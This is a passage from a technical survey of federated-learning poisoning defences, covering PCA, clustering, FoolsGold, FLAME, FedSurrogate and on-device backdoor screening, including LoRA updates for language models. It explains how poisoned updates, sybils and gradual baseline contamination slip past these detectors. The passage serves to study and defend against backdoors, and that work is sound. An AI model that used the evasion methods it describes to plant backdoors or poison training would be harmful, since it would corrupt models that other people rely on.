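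*FLGuard* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested divide-and-conquer alongside its own method, with 20 per cent of clients malicious. The tests used CIFAR-10, with data identically distributed across clients, and FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters from 3,400 people, 60 of whom took part in each round. The Min-Max attack shifts malicious updates as far as it can while staying within the spread of the honest ones, and the tests included two versions that shift them in different directions.

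| Attack on divide-and-conquer | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Min-Max, against the average honest update | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| Min-Max, equal change to every parameter | 71.6% | 5.3% |
| Reversed updates | 73.5% | 81.4% |

The filter worked in all the CIFAR-10 cases shown, though another attack in the same experiments, Min-Sum, reduced accuracy on that dataset to 60.1 per cent. On FEMNIST, one direction of attack did little damage and the other destroyed the model. This fits the variance condition, since the top component may capture real differences between writers instead of the attack, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm that explanation. Two kinds of label flipping did almost no harm on FEMNIST, leaving accuracy between 83.5 and 84.2 per cent.

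Divide-and-conquer needs an estimate of the number of attackers, because it removes a fixed multiple of that number of updates in every round. If a server expects 12 attackers among 60 clients and removes 12 updates, its false-positive rate in a round without attackers is 20 per cent. The effect on average accuracy can still be small. Without attackers, Lee and colleagues measured 83.9 per cent on FEMNIST with the filter and 84.1 per cent with plain averaging. These averages don't show whether the filter kept removing the same unusual writers.

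### Components from earlier rounds

Tripathi and colleagues compute their components from past aggregated updates, so poisoned updates in the current round can't influence them. Their method, SpectralKrum, stores the 50 most recent aggregated updates, centres them, discards the longest and shortest, and computes the components of the rest. It describes each new client update by its coordinates on these components and applies Krum, a rule that selects the updates closest to their neighbours. It then drops any selected update whose residual exceeds a threshold, averages the remaining selected updates and stores the result for later rounds.

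The threshold is the 98th percentile of the residuals of the stored aggregated updates, which are less noisy than client updates. If clients' residuals are independent, averaging ten of them makes the typical residual about 3.2 times smaller. Honest clients could then exceed the threshold routinely, rather than 2 per cent of the time. If no selected update passes in a round, the algorithm keeps the one with the smallest residual. A threshold for client updates should come from the residuals of honest client updates, preferably ones the server did not use to compute the components.

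Tripathi and colleagues compared SpectralKrum with eight other defences under seven attacks, using CIFAR-10 with a very uneven label split (α = 0.1). SpectralKrum was competitive against reversed updates and attackers who try to imitate the learned components. It had no consistent advantage against label flips or Min-Max, and the researchers conclude that such updates remain indistinguishable from honest ones in the components and residuals.

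The clear groups in the plots of Tolpegin and colleagues need not contradict this, because those plots used only the output weights of the relevant class, with data identically distributed across clients. SpectralKrum examines the whole update on very uneven data, where an honest client with hardly any examples of dogs may also push the model away from recognising dogs.

### Contaminated baselines and robust PCA

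If a detector refits its principal components to recent rounds, poisoned updates in those rounds can change the components. Suppose the detector keeps one component, and honest updates have a variance of 4 along their main direction and 1 along another direction, a. If 10 per cent of the updates in the baseline are shifted by 6 along a, they add 0.09 × 36 = 3.24 to the variance there. The total of 4.24 exceeds 4, so the component now points along a. Later attacks along a then leave no residual, whatever their size, and the normal variation between honest clients along their original main direction is counted as residual.

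Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), with a PCA detector for unusual traffic on a backbone network. The attacker adds junk traffic to the data the detector learns from, which turns the components towards the route of the planned attack. Increasing the junk gradually over several retraining periods makes the contamination harder to notice. In federated training, an attacker can do the same with a series of small, consistent shifts in its updates. One attack on SpectralKrum slowly moves the defence's stored history in this way. Discarding the longest and shortest stored updates offers little protection if the contaminated ones have normal lengths.

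*ANTIDOTE* defends against poisoning with robust PCA, which looks for directions of large spread using a measure that a few extreme values can't dominate. One such measure is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. Suppose nine honest clients have the coordinates −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 along some direction, and an attacker joins them at 20.

| Measure of spread | Nine honest clients | With the attacker |
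|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.5 | 36.5 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Ordinary PCA would almost certainly have this direction as its top component. Robust PCA is unlikely to, so the attacker's update keeps a large residual.

The name robust PCA also covers a different method, which splits the matrix of updates into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S:

X = L + S

L is meant to contain the patterns that clients share, and S the isolated irregularities. The method suits an attack that changes a few parameters. A poisoned update usually changes many, so it is not sparse. Several attackers who send similar updates also create a shared pattern that can end up in L, and a server that treats L as the clean part would then keep the attack.

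Both kinds of robust PCA assume that contamination is rare. Honest clients with unusual data are also rare, so the method ignores their direction as it would an attacker's. Protecting the baseline can therefore increase the false-positive rate for these clients. A server can reduce these false positives by treating a large residual as a reason to monitor the client over further rounds, using CUSUM to add up the evidence.

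### PCA inside larger detectors

Newer methods often combine PCA with other steps, which makes its contribution harder to judge. *FLGuard* (not the similarly named encrypted defence mentioned earlier) first selects 3,072 parameters in two ways, by high variance and at random. For each selection, it trains a neural network to produce similar representations for an update and a slightly noisy copy of it. PCA reduces the representations to two dimensions, clustering divides them into two groups, and the server keeps only the clients that fall in the larger group both times. In the FEMNIST test where divide-and-conquer ended at 5.3 per cent, Lee and colleagues report 82.6 per cent for *FLGuard*. Both methods use PCA, so the gain must come from other parts, such as the learned representation or the clustering.

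*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) measures what PCA adds. In its experiments, 20 clients spent three rounds training a model to recognise handwritten digits, and 30 to 48 per cent of them flipped labels. The server uses PCA to reduce each update to five components, clusters the results, and tests each client's model on a separate set of digits. It combines these measurements into a trust score that determines each client's weight.

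| Version of SecureFed | Detection rate | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75% | 92.5% |
| Without PCA | 66.75% | 91.6% |
| Without the separate test data | 38.25% | 88.5% |
| Without the trust score | 45.05% | 89.3% |

PCA adds about 8 percentage points to the detection rate, and the server's own labelled test digits add about 37. Most of the gain therefore comes from a kind of data that many servers don't have. Kavuri and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the detector. The precision and recall they publish measure how well the model recognises digits. All the clients had similar data, and they acknowledge that treating divergent clients as malicious becomes less reliable when clients' data differ.

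### STAR-FL

The most recent of these systems is STAR-FL. Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, use it against backdoors, with ten of 20 clients taking part in each round. The malicious clients add a small plus sign to pictures from one class and change their labels, for example from dog to horse. The defence has three parts:

- PCA reduces the last-layer updates to two dimensions and k-means, a standard clustering method, divides them into two groups. The method suspects the group whose members are more alike, on the theory that attackers share a goal while honest clients have varied data.
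- A history check compares each client's update with a running average of its earlier ones and looks for clients that have changed direction.
- For each parameter, a sign rule counts how far the remaining clients agree on whether it should rise or fall. If they agree too little, the server applies the change in reverse.

In the comparison with other defences, 30 per cent of clients were malicious. The attackers poisoned every third round on the first two data sets. Tabassum and Wu split the third, CIFAR-100, unevenly with α = 0.7. It has a hundred classes, and on it the attackers poisoned every round and enlarged their updates. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on clean pictures.

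| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% / 92.3% | 77.5% / 78.1% | 52% / 59.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.4% / 91.3% | 66.0% / 72.4% | 34% / 42.8% |
| Sign rule in its original form | 48.6% / 91.0% | 43.6% / 74.7% | 21% / 51.7% |
| STAR-FL | 3.6% / 90.0% | 4.1% / 72.6% | 7% / 53.6% |

STAR-FL reduces the attack's success far more than the others, but its accuracy is 2 to 6 points lower than that of plain averaging. Tabassum and Wu ran its parts separately to find out which one is responsible, but with only 10 per cent of clients malicious.

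| Parts in use | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA and clustering | 2.0% / 92.1% | 4.6% / 78.2% |
| History check | 1.9% / 92.2% | 6.5% / 78.3% |
| PCA, clustering and history | 2.6% / 92.2% | 4.2% / 78.0% |
| Sign rule | 1.3% / 91.3% | 4.7% / 75.3% |
| All three parts | 2.3% / 91.5% | 3.2% / 74.6% |

Every version does about equally well against this weaker attack, including the two without PCA. The standard test sets have 1,000 pictures per class, so the gap between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent on Fashion-MNIST is seven pictures. The separate tests also don't include plain averaging at 10 per cent malicious, so they don't show how well the attack would work without a defence. They do suggest that the sign rule causes most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, since accuracy was 78.2 per cent with the PCA step alone.

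With two malicious clients out of 20 and ten clients per round, exactly one of the two takes part in about 53 per cent of rounds. A single poisoned update has no similar update to be grouped with, so the grouping rule may flag honest clients instead. The rule also labels one of its two groups as suspicious in rounds when nobody attacks. The number of honest updates the server then discards depends on how it combines this label with the history check. In the description, the server excludes a client only if both checks flag it, but in the pseudocode it excludes a client if either check does. The pseudocode version would produce many more false alarms. The published results include neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate, so they don't show how many honest updates were discarded.

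The defence was weaker on uneven data, even though Tabassum and Wu had adapted it by setting the number of groups automatically and leaving out a step that removed outliers. With 30 per cent of clients malicious and α = 0.5, the attack succeeded 20.1 per cent of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was only 42.7 per cent. The paper doesn't report results without the defence for the same split, so it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy comes from the uneven data and how much from discarding honest updates.

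### Updates to low-rank adapters

The experiments above all use image classifiers. Clients that fine-tune a large language model often send a low-rank adapter instead of a full update. They keep the original weights W fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, each client sends 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

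The smaller p helps PCA, but different pairs of B and A can have the same product and therefore the same effect on the model. In the smallest case, B and A are single numbers.

| Client | B | A | Product | Distance from the first client's (B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First honest client | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Second honest client | −2 | −3 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Attacker | −2 | 3 | −6 | 4 |

The two honest clients change the model identically, but a detector that applies PCA to B and A would place the first honest client closer to the attacker than to the second. Honest clients' B and A are unlikely to differ this much within one round, because all clients start from the same adapter, but smaller differences can still add noise unrelated to the model's behaviour.

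The server can avoid the ambiguity by analysing the products. It doesn't need to write them out in full, since PCA requires only the inner products between clients. For two clients these are

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

and both matrices in brackets are only 8 × 8 for a rank-8 adapter. Subtracting the starting adapter adds a few more terms of the same form. Another option is to give all clients the same fixed A and let them train only B. The product then determines B as long as the rows of A are linearly independent, and the server can apply PCA to B directly, though distances between the B matrices match distances between the products only if those rows are also at right angles and of equal length.

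## Separating honest and poisoned updates by clustering

Clustering sorts a round's updates into groups of similar ones, either directly or after PCA has reduced each update to a few coordinates. The groups are unlabeled, so a detector also needs a rule for deciding which group is poisoned. Its designer has to choose a distance measure, a clustering algorithm, the number of groups and the rule for discarding a group. Most false alarms come from the last two choices.

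### Measuring distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two updates and depends on both their lengths and their directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The table gives the distances of three updates from an honest update of (0.2, −0.1).

| Other update | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
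|---|---|---|
| Honest client that trained for longer: (0.6, −0.3) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Attacker: (0.1, 0.2) | 0.32 | 1 |
| Attacker who multiplies an honest update by ten: (2, −1) | 2.01 | 0 |

Euclidean distance puts the first attacker closer than the honest client that trained for longer. Cosine distance corrects this but can't detect the scaled update, so a detector that clusters by angle needs a separate limit on length. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) clusters by cosine distance and then clips the remaining updates to the median length.

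However, their pseudocode compares whole models rather than updates. This can hide an attack, as it can in Han and colleagues' cosine check, so an implementation should subtract the starting model from each model before comparing them.

### K-means and hierarchical clustering

K-means divides the updates into a preset number of groups, k:

1. Place k centres, for example at k randomly chosen updates.
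2. Assign each update to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the updates assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no update changes group.

Suppose six honest clients have the scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.0 along the first principal component. With k = 2 and starting centres at 1.0 and 2.0, the four low scores go to one centre and the two high scores to the other. The centres move to 1.15 and 1.95, no score changes group, and the algorithm stops.

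Two-means always returns two groups, even when no one is attacking. A server that treats the smaller group as malicious would discard the clients at 1.9 and 2.0, a third of its honest clients. It would discard some honest clients in every attack-free round, though the number varies.

Two groups can also be too few to isolate the poisoned updates. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor and others submit random models. Two-means puts the random models in one group and leaves the backdoored models in the other with the honest ones. An attacker can defeat clustering with any fixed number of groups in the same way, by mounting enough different attacks at once.

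Hierarchical clustering doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It starts with every update in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The server then chooses a distance at which to cut the tree. If the distance between two groups is measured between their nearest members, every merge in the example happens at 0.1 except the last, which happens at 0.6. A cut at 0.5 therefore gives two groups, and a cut at 0.7 gives one.

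The right cut-off depends on how much honest updates normally differ, which changes during training. On all three data sets that Nguyen and colleagues measured, honest updates became shorter in later rounds, so a Euclidean cut-off that suits the start of training would be too loose later.

### Density-based clustering

Density-based methods group updates that lie close together and allow some updates to belong to no group. DBSCAN uses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An update with at least that many neighbours within the radius starts a group. The group takes in those neighbours, then the neighbours of any member that also has enough of them, and so on. DBSCAN treats updates left outside every group as noise.

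The data therefore determine the number of groups, but the radius is hard to choose. Too small a radius causes honest updates to be treated as noise, while too large a radius means that a chain of poisoned updates, each within the radius of the next, can connect a distant attacker's update to the honest group.

HDBSCAN clusters updates without a fixed radius. It builds a tree much like the one in hierarchical clustering, tracks how groups split as the radius shrinks, and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of densities. It can therefore find a tight group and a loose one in the same data. The main setting is the minimum number of updates in a group.

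FLAME sets this minimum at just over half the clients. At most one group can then exist, and the server discards everything outside it as an outlier. The minimum is four for the six honest scores. The scores from 1.0 to 1.3 form a dense group of exactly that size, so 1.9 and 2.0 become outliers and the server loses the same third of its honest clients as with two-means. Although HDBSCAN can find a single group, that group may not include every honest client.

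### Testing whether there are two groups

The gap statistic tests whether a split is justified before the server discards any updates. Let W_k be the sum of squared distances from each update to the centre of its group when there are k groups. For the six scores, W₁ is 0.908 and W₂ is 0.055, a reduction of 94 per cent. Splitting always reduces the sum, so this figure means little alone. Six evenly spaced scores from 1.0 to 2.0 have no groups, but splitting them still reduces the sum from 0.70 to 0.16, or by 77 per cent.

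The gap statistic compares the real data with random data that have no groups:

Gap(k) = average of log W_k over the random sets − log W_k for the real updates

Each random set has as many points as the real data, spread uniformly over the same range. The server accepts two groups only if Gap(2) exceeds Gap(1) by more than roughly the standard deviation of log W₂ across the random sets. Otherwise it treats all the updates as one group and keeps them.

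Six scores are too few for a reliable answer, because random sets of that size vary widely. With 60 honest clients in the same pattern, 40 scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 and 20 scoring around 1.9 to 2.0, the test would clearly and correctly find two groups, because there are two kinds of honest client. The gap statistic stops the server from splitting a round that has no groups, but it doesn't show whether a real group is malicious. The test can also run on other quantities, such as the scores FLDetector builds up for each client over several rounds.

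### When the majority is malicious

After splitting the updates into two groups, most detectors keep the larger one. This relies on most clients in the round being honest, which may not be true even if most clients in the whole federation are. The table gives the chance that malicious clients make up at least half of a random draw from 100 clients.

| Malicious clients among 100 | 10 drawn per round | 20 drawn per round |
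|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 30 | 14% | 3.1% |

With 20 malicious clients and ten clients drawn per round, about five rounds in 200 will be at least half malicious. Most of these are ties, but malicious clients have an outright majority in 0.4 per cent of rounds, so this will more likely than not happen at least once in 200 rounds. If the clustering perfectly separates honest from malicious clients in a round with a malicious majority, the server discards every honest update and averages only the poisoned ones, which is worse than having no detector. Ties are also dangerous, because FLAME requires a group of at least six of the ten clients, so any group it accepts in a tie contains a malicious client.

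Drawing more clients per round is the simplest remedy. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on a population of 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, varying the number drawn each round between 60 and 90. FLAME removed the backdoor every time, which shows that it can handle a changing share of attackers. But that share could never exceed 42 per cent, so the test does not show what happens when a small draw happens to include a higher share.

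### Scattered outliers or near-duplicates

The majority rule assumes that honest updates resemble one another and poisoned ones differ from them. Like STAR-FL, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) starts from the opposite assumption, that poisoned updates are suspiciously alike. It focuses on sybils, which are fake clients controlled by one attacker.

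Their example shows why counting clients can be misleading. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and two sybils trained on 1s labelled as 7s. Only one honest client had any 1s, so the sybils outnumbered honest clients two to one on that digit. The final model classified 96.2 per cent of 1s as 7s.

The FoolsGold defence reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, which averages out noise from small training batches, and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. A client's initial weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes them towards 0 or 1. With the setting used in the published tests, rescaled weights below about 0.38 become 0 and those above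 about 0.62 become 1.

If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, for example, each starts with a weight of 0.05. If the most distinctive honest client starts with 0.8, FoolsGold rescales the sybils' weights to 0.06 and then reduces them to 0. A correction protects honest clients who happen to resemble a sybil. If an honest client's closest match is a sybil with a similarity of 0.5, and that sybil's own highest similarity is 0.95, FoolsGold multiplies the 0.5 by 0.5/0.95, which reduces it to 0.26.

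With FoolsGold, the attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time in tests with ten honest clients and five sybils, whether each client held a single class or a representative sample of all classes. FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, and it prevented an attack by 990 sybils in a system with only ten honest clients. It performed worst against a lone attacker, whose updates have no near-duplicates.

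Outlier rules have the reverse problem. Fung and colleagues ran Multi-Krum, which removes a preset number of the updates farthest from their neighbours, on clients with very different data. The sybils' updates varied less than the honest ones, so Multi-Krum removed honest clients. Combining the two methods, with Multi-Krum set to remove one update per round, stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time.

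The following table shows how each assumption treats different clients when the honest majority is reasonably compact.

| Who sends the update | Rule against outliers | Rule against near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker with an unusual update | Flags | Misses |
| Coordinated minority of attackers | Flags, unless honest updates are more scattered | Flags |
| One honest client with unusual data | Wrongly flags | Keeps |
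| Several honest clients with the same unusual data | Wrongly flags | Wrongly flags |

The last row could describe three rural clinics that use the same old scanner. Their updates lie far from the majority and close to one another, so both rules count against them. Combining the rules catches more kinds of attack but does not protect these clinics. Honest clients can look like colluders even without shared equipment. In a test on network-intrusion data with one attacker, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with it.

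### Auror and FLAME

Auror, published in 2016, is an early defence that used k-means to find poisoned contributions. According to Fung and colleagues, it selects the most important model features, clusters the changes that clients make to them, and removes small groups that lie farther away than a threshold. This threshold could let the server keep all the updates in a round where none are poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention a threshold, and describe the method as k-means with two clusters, followed by automatic removal of the smaller one.

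The FLAME paper compared its defence with reimplementations of Auror and other defences. The attackers planted a backdoor while limiting how far their models differed from honest ones. The tests covered next-word prediction on Reddit posts, classification of CIFAR-10 photographs and detection of malware in network traffic. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on the ordinary task.

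| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Auror | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 96.6% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

On CIFAR-10, Auror was worse than no defence. Every model it rejected across the three tests came from an honest client, so the rejections increased the attackers' share of the average. One would expect this failure if two-means split the honest clients and Auror discarded the smaller group. The results may overstate the original method's weakness if the version tested had no distance threshold.

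FLAME also rejected many honest models. Of the models it rejected, 22.2 per cent were malicious on Reddit, 23.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 59.5 per cent on network traffic. Nguyen and colleagues call this share the "true-positive rate", a term that usually means the share of malicious models that were rejected. No malicious model passed the clustering on Reddit or network traffic, but 13.8 per cent of the models accepted on CIFAR-10 were malicious.

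The backdoor still failed on CIFAR-10 because FLAME does more than cluster updates. The server also clips the accepted updates and adds random noise to the combined model to erase what remains of a backdoor. With clustering, a small amount of noise is enough. In a network-traffic test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the lowest noise level alone left the attack success rate at 100 per cent. Adding the same noise after clustering reduced the attack success rate to zero but left accuracy at 80.5 per cent, and adding clipping restored accuracy to 100 per cent.

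When Nguyen and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 data very uneven between clients, FLAME's clustering no longer detected the poisoned models, but the full defence still kept the backdoor from working. A low attack success rate for FLAME is therefore not evidence that its clustering separates honest from poisoned updates.

### Known honest clients in EnCAgg

A server that already knows a few honest clients can use them to identify the honest group, without counting members. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, build a detector around this idea. In each round the server:

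- reduces the updates to two dimensions with PCA;
- takes the distances between all pairs of known honest clients and sets DBSCAN's radius to one of the smaller ones (with five known clients there are ten distances, and the published setting picks the second smallest);
- runs DBSCAN, with a minimum of five updates to a neighbourhood, and treats the group containing the two clients that set the radius as honest, or the nearest group if both of them count as noise;
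- drops members of that group that lie more than three radii from every known honest client, which limits chains of poisoned updates.

DBSCAN may still label updates from honest clients with unusual data as noise. EnCAgg therefore keeps the noise points for a second round of clustering and trains a small neural network to place artificial points around the edge of the honest group. When DBSCAN runs again, the artificial points can link the group to honest updates that were slightly too far away before. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the group.

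Zhang and colleagues tested attacks meant to reduce general accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The percentages in the table, which are for the Min-Max attack, are upper limits because malicious clients could switch between honest and poisoned updates from round to round.

| Defence | Accuracy, up to 10% malicious | Accuracy, up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.3% | 15.6% |
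| FLTrust, which compares updates with one from the server's own clean data | 53.4% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian, which clusters each layer and trusts the majority | 80.1% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 80.6% | 80.4% |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached 82.0 per cent accuracy and EnCAgg 81.6 per cent. FLGuardian collapsed when 60 per cent of clients were malicious, which shows the limit of the majority rule. EnCAgg works beyond that limit.

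It is less clear how much of this success comes from clustering. Of the 20 clients, 12 are malicious and eight are honest, and the method allows the server to know up to four of the honest ones. The server could average only those four, and EnCAgg already falls back on the known clients when it can't find an honest group. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their method with this alternative. Four honest clients might train nearly as good a model as eight if all the clients had similar data, but the researchers don't report how they divided the data.

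It also gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so the number of honest updates lost is unknown. On a news-recommendation task, removing the artificial points reduced performance by only about 0.1 points, and removing PCA reduced it by about 0.7. The tests include no backdoors. In practice, a client is "known honest" only if its data are also clean, which the operator of a phone network can rarely check.

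### Clustering only the layers that differ most

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce false alarms when clients have non-identical data. For each layer of the model, the server computes the average cosine distance between clients' updates. It selects the five layers with the largest distances, on the theory that a backdoor concentrates there, and applies HDBSCAN to those layers alone. As in FLAME, the trusted group must contain more than half the clients.

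In a second step, the server reviews the result by scoring each client on how its weights in a fixed set of layers relate to the average direction of training. It averages these scores over rounds, then moves clients with extreme scores out of the trusted group and returns some suspects to it. The paper is inconsistent about what the score means. In the text, honest clients score high, but in the algorithm, suspects with low scores are returned to the trusted group.

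For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the selected layers of the model with those of the most similar trusted client, then includes the result at 30 per cent of the normal weight. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the server discarded the model entirely.

The experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. Labels were split unevenly, with α = 0.5. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate. FoolsGold assigns weights to clients but doesn't flag them, so Abacha and colleagues counted a client as flagged if its weight fell below one half. Neurotoxin is an attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

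| Test | FoolsGold | FLAME | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary backdoor | 34.7% / 27.3% | 100% / 31.5% | 100% / 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | 62.0% / 42.1% | 99.8% / 31.9% | 99.8% / 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 99.3% / 32.5% | 100% / 31.9% | 99.0% / 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Neurotoxin | 99.8% / 1.0% | 100% / 31.9% | 98.8% / 7.9% |

FedSurrogate detects nearly every attacker with far fewer false positives than FLAME. The paper also claims that FedSurrogate has the lowest false-positive rate in every test, but FoolsGold has a lower rate in the last row of the table.

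FLAME's false-positive rate barely changes between tests, probably because of its minimum group size. With 20 clients, the smallest allowed group is 11. If FLAME keeps exactly 11 honest clients and rejects the other nine, it wrongly flags five of the 16 honest ones, or 31.25 per cent. The measured rates are all close to that figure, which suggests that HDBSCAN nearly always returns the densest group it is allowed to, as it did with the six scores.

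Suppose FedSurrogate's clustering also trusts 11 of 20 clients and leaves nine suspects. The server clears only suspects whose score is at or below the suspects' median, so it clears at most five, barring ties. If four clients are attackers and all four are among the suspects, that is enough to clear every honest suspect. In a round without attackers, at least four honest clients would remain under suspicion, a false-positive rate of at least 20 per cent. Abacha and colleagues don't report the rate for attack-free rounds, which are likely to be the most common in a real deployment.

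The results also depend on the maximum score at which a suspect can be rescued. On CIFAR-10, raising this cap from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the false-positive rate from 24.7 to 3.7 per cent, and the detection rate was still 99.8 per cent. The experimenters chose 0.4 based on this test, but an operator who doesn't know which clients are malicious can't tune the cap this way.

Honest clients also have to outnumber malicious ones by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed below 1.6 per cent with up to 35 per cent of clients malicious, but rose to 15.3 per cent when 40 per cent were malicious and 74.9 per cent when 45 per cent were.

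FedSurrogate's false-positive rate was highest against an attack that poisons only the few layers a backdoor needs. On CIFAR-10 it reached 16.4 per cent, a result that the paper's headline claim of less than 10 per cent excludes. At that rate, the server wrongly flags an average of between two and three of the 16 honest clients per round. The published figures don't show whether these are different clients each time or the same few with unusual data. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 also fell to 95.5 per cent, though the backdoor still worked only 1.1 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-100, the same attack produced a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent.

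## Screening training data on the device

Software on the client's own device can check training examples for poisoning before they influence an update. It may catch poisoning that the update doesn't reveal, since honest and poisoned updates can be identical even when the examples behind them differ. It also works under secure aggregation, because nobody else has to see the data.

### When screening helps

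Screening protects an honest client whose data somebody else has corrupted, such as a phone owner who saved doctored pictures from the web. The phone drops the poisoned pictures and still contributes what it learns from the rest, whereas a server that detects a poisoned update usually discards all of it, including what the phone learned from clean pictures.

A malicious client can skip the screen, run it and still train on the rejected examples, or falsify the result. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ovi and Gangopadhyay, 2025), clients screen their own labels and may send the server a "health score" for their data. An attacker who controls the client's software can report a perfect score.

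Screening matters most in personalisation, where a device adapts a model to its owner and keeps the result. The update never goes to a server, and there are no other clients' updates to compare it with or to average with it and dilute the poison. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, compared training alone with training together by simulating 100 vehicles, 94 of them with data, that learn to recognise messages from a flooding attack. When one vehicle trained alone and 10 per cent of its examples carried a trigger, it accepted 94 per cent of triggered attack messages as benign. When 3 per cent of its examples were poisoned, it still accepted 83 per cent. When vehicles averaged their models with their neighbours', the attacker had to poison 70 vehicles to reach 90 per cent across the network, and poisoning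 ten barely achieved 20 per cent. However, a poisoned personal model harms only the device that trained it.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, screen examples by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its answer. A trigger that reliably predicts a label is useful to the network during training, so the network tends to amplify it. The trigger may be one pixel in the picture and still dominate the activations. The method has five steps:

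1. Train the model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples with one label and record each one's activations in a late layer.
3. Centre the activations and score each example by its squared projection on the top singular vector, as divide-and-conquer does with updates.
4. Remove the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every label, then retrain from scratch.

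Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, of which 50 are poisoned, and the operator expects at most 50. Good examples vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the poisoned ones by 12 in one direction. The poison moves the class average by 0.6, so relative to it the good examples are centred at −0.6 and the poisoned ones at 11.4. A typical poisoned example scores about 130, while hardly any good one scores above 16. The 75 highest scores then include all 50 poisoned examples and 25 good ones, a false-positive rate of 2.6 per cent.

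The rule removes 75 examples whatever the scores look like.

| Class of 1,000 examples | Poisoned removed | Good removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned, scores separate perfectly | 50 | 25 |
| 50 poisoned, scores unrelated to the trigger | about 4 | about 71 |
| None poisoned | 0 | 75 |

The device has no information about which class is under attack, so it has to screen them all. With ten such classes and poison in only one, it removes 750 examples, at least 700 of them good. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, ran the rule on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 photographs, and it removed 15 per cent of the data, the share it would remove if set to allow for 10 per cent poison. Accuracy after retraining fell only from 92.0 to 90.9 per cent. But the rule removes the examples most extreme along the main direction of variation, so the loss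 may fall mainly on rare kinds of picture.

In the original tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a small trigger to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Before screening, the backdoor worked on 74 to 99.9 per cent of triggered test pictures in their 16 main experiments. Screening removed every poisoned picture in nine experiments and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the model gave the attacker's label less than one percentage point more often than a model trained on clean data. They also tested a deliberately mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and poisoning it with cars. Screening removed every poisoned picture from this class too.

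The rule did much worse against poison that lies close to the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which it flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, although choosing 135 at random would have caught about 17.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same activations but look for two groups instead of extreme scores. They record the last hidden layer for each class and reduce it to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and worked better for them than PCA. They then split the class with two-means and tried three ways of judging whether the split reflects poison:

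- Relative size. Poison should form a group about as large as the poisoned share, while a clean class tends to split more evenly.
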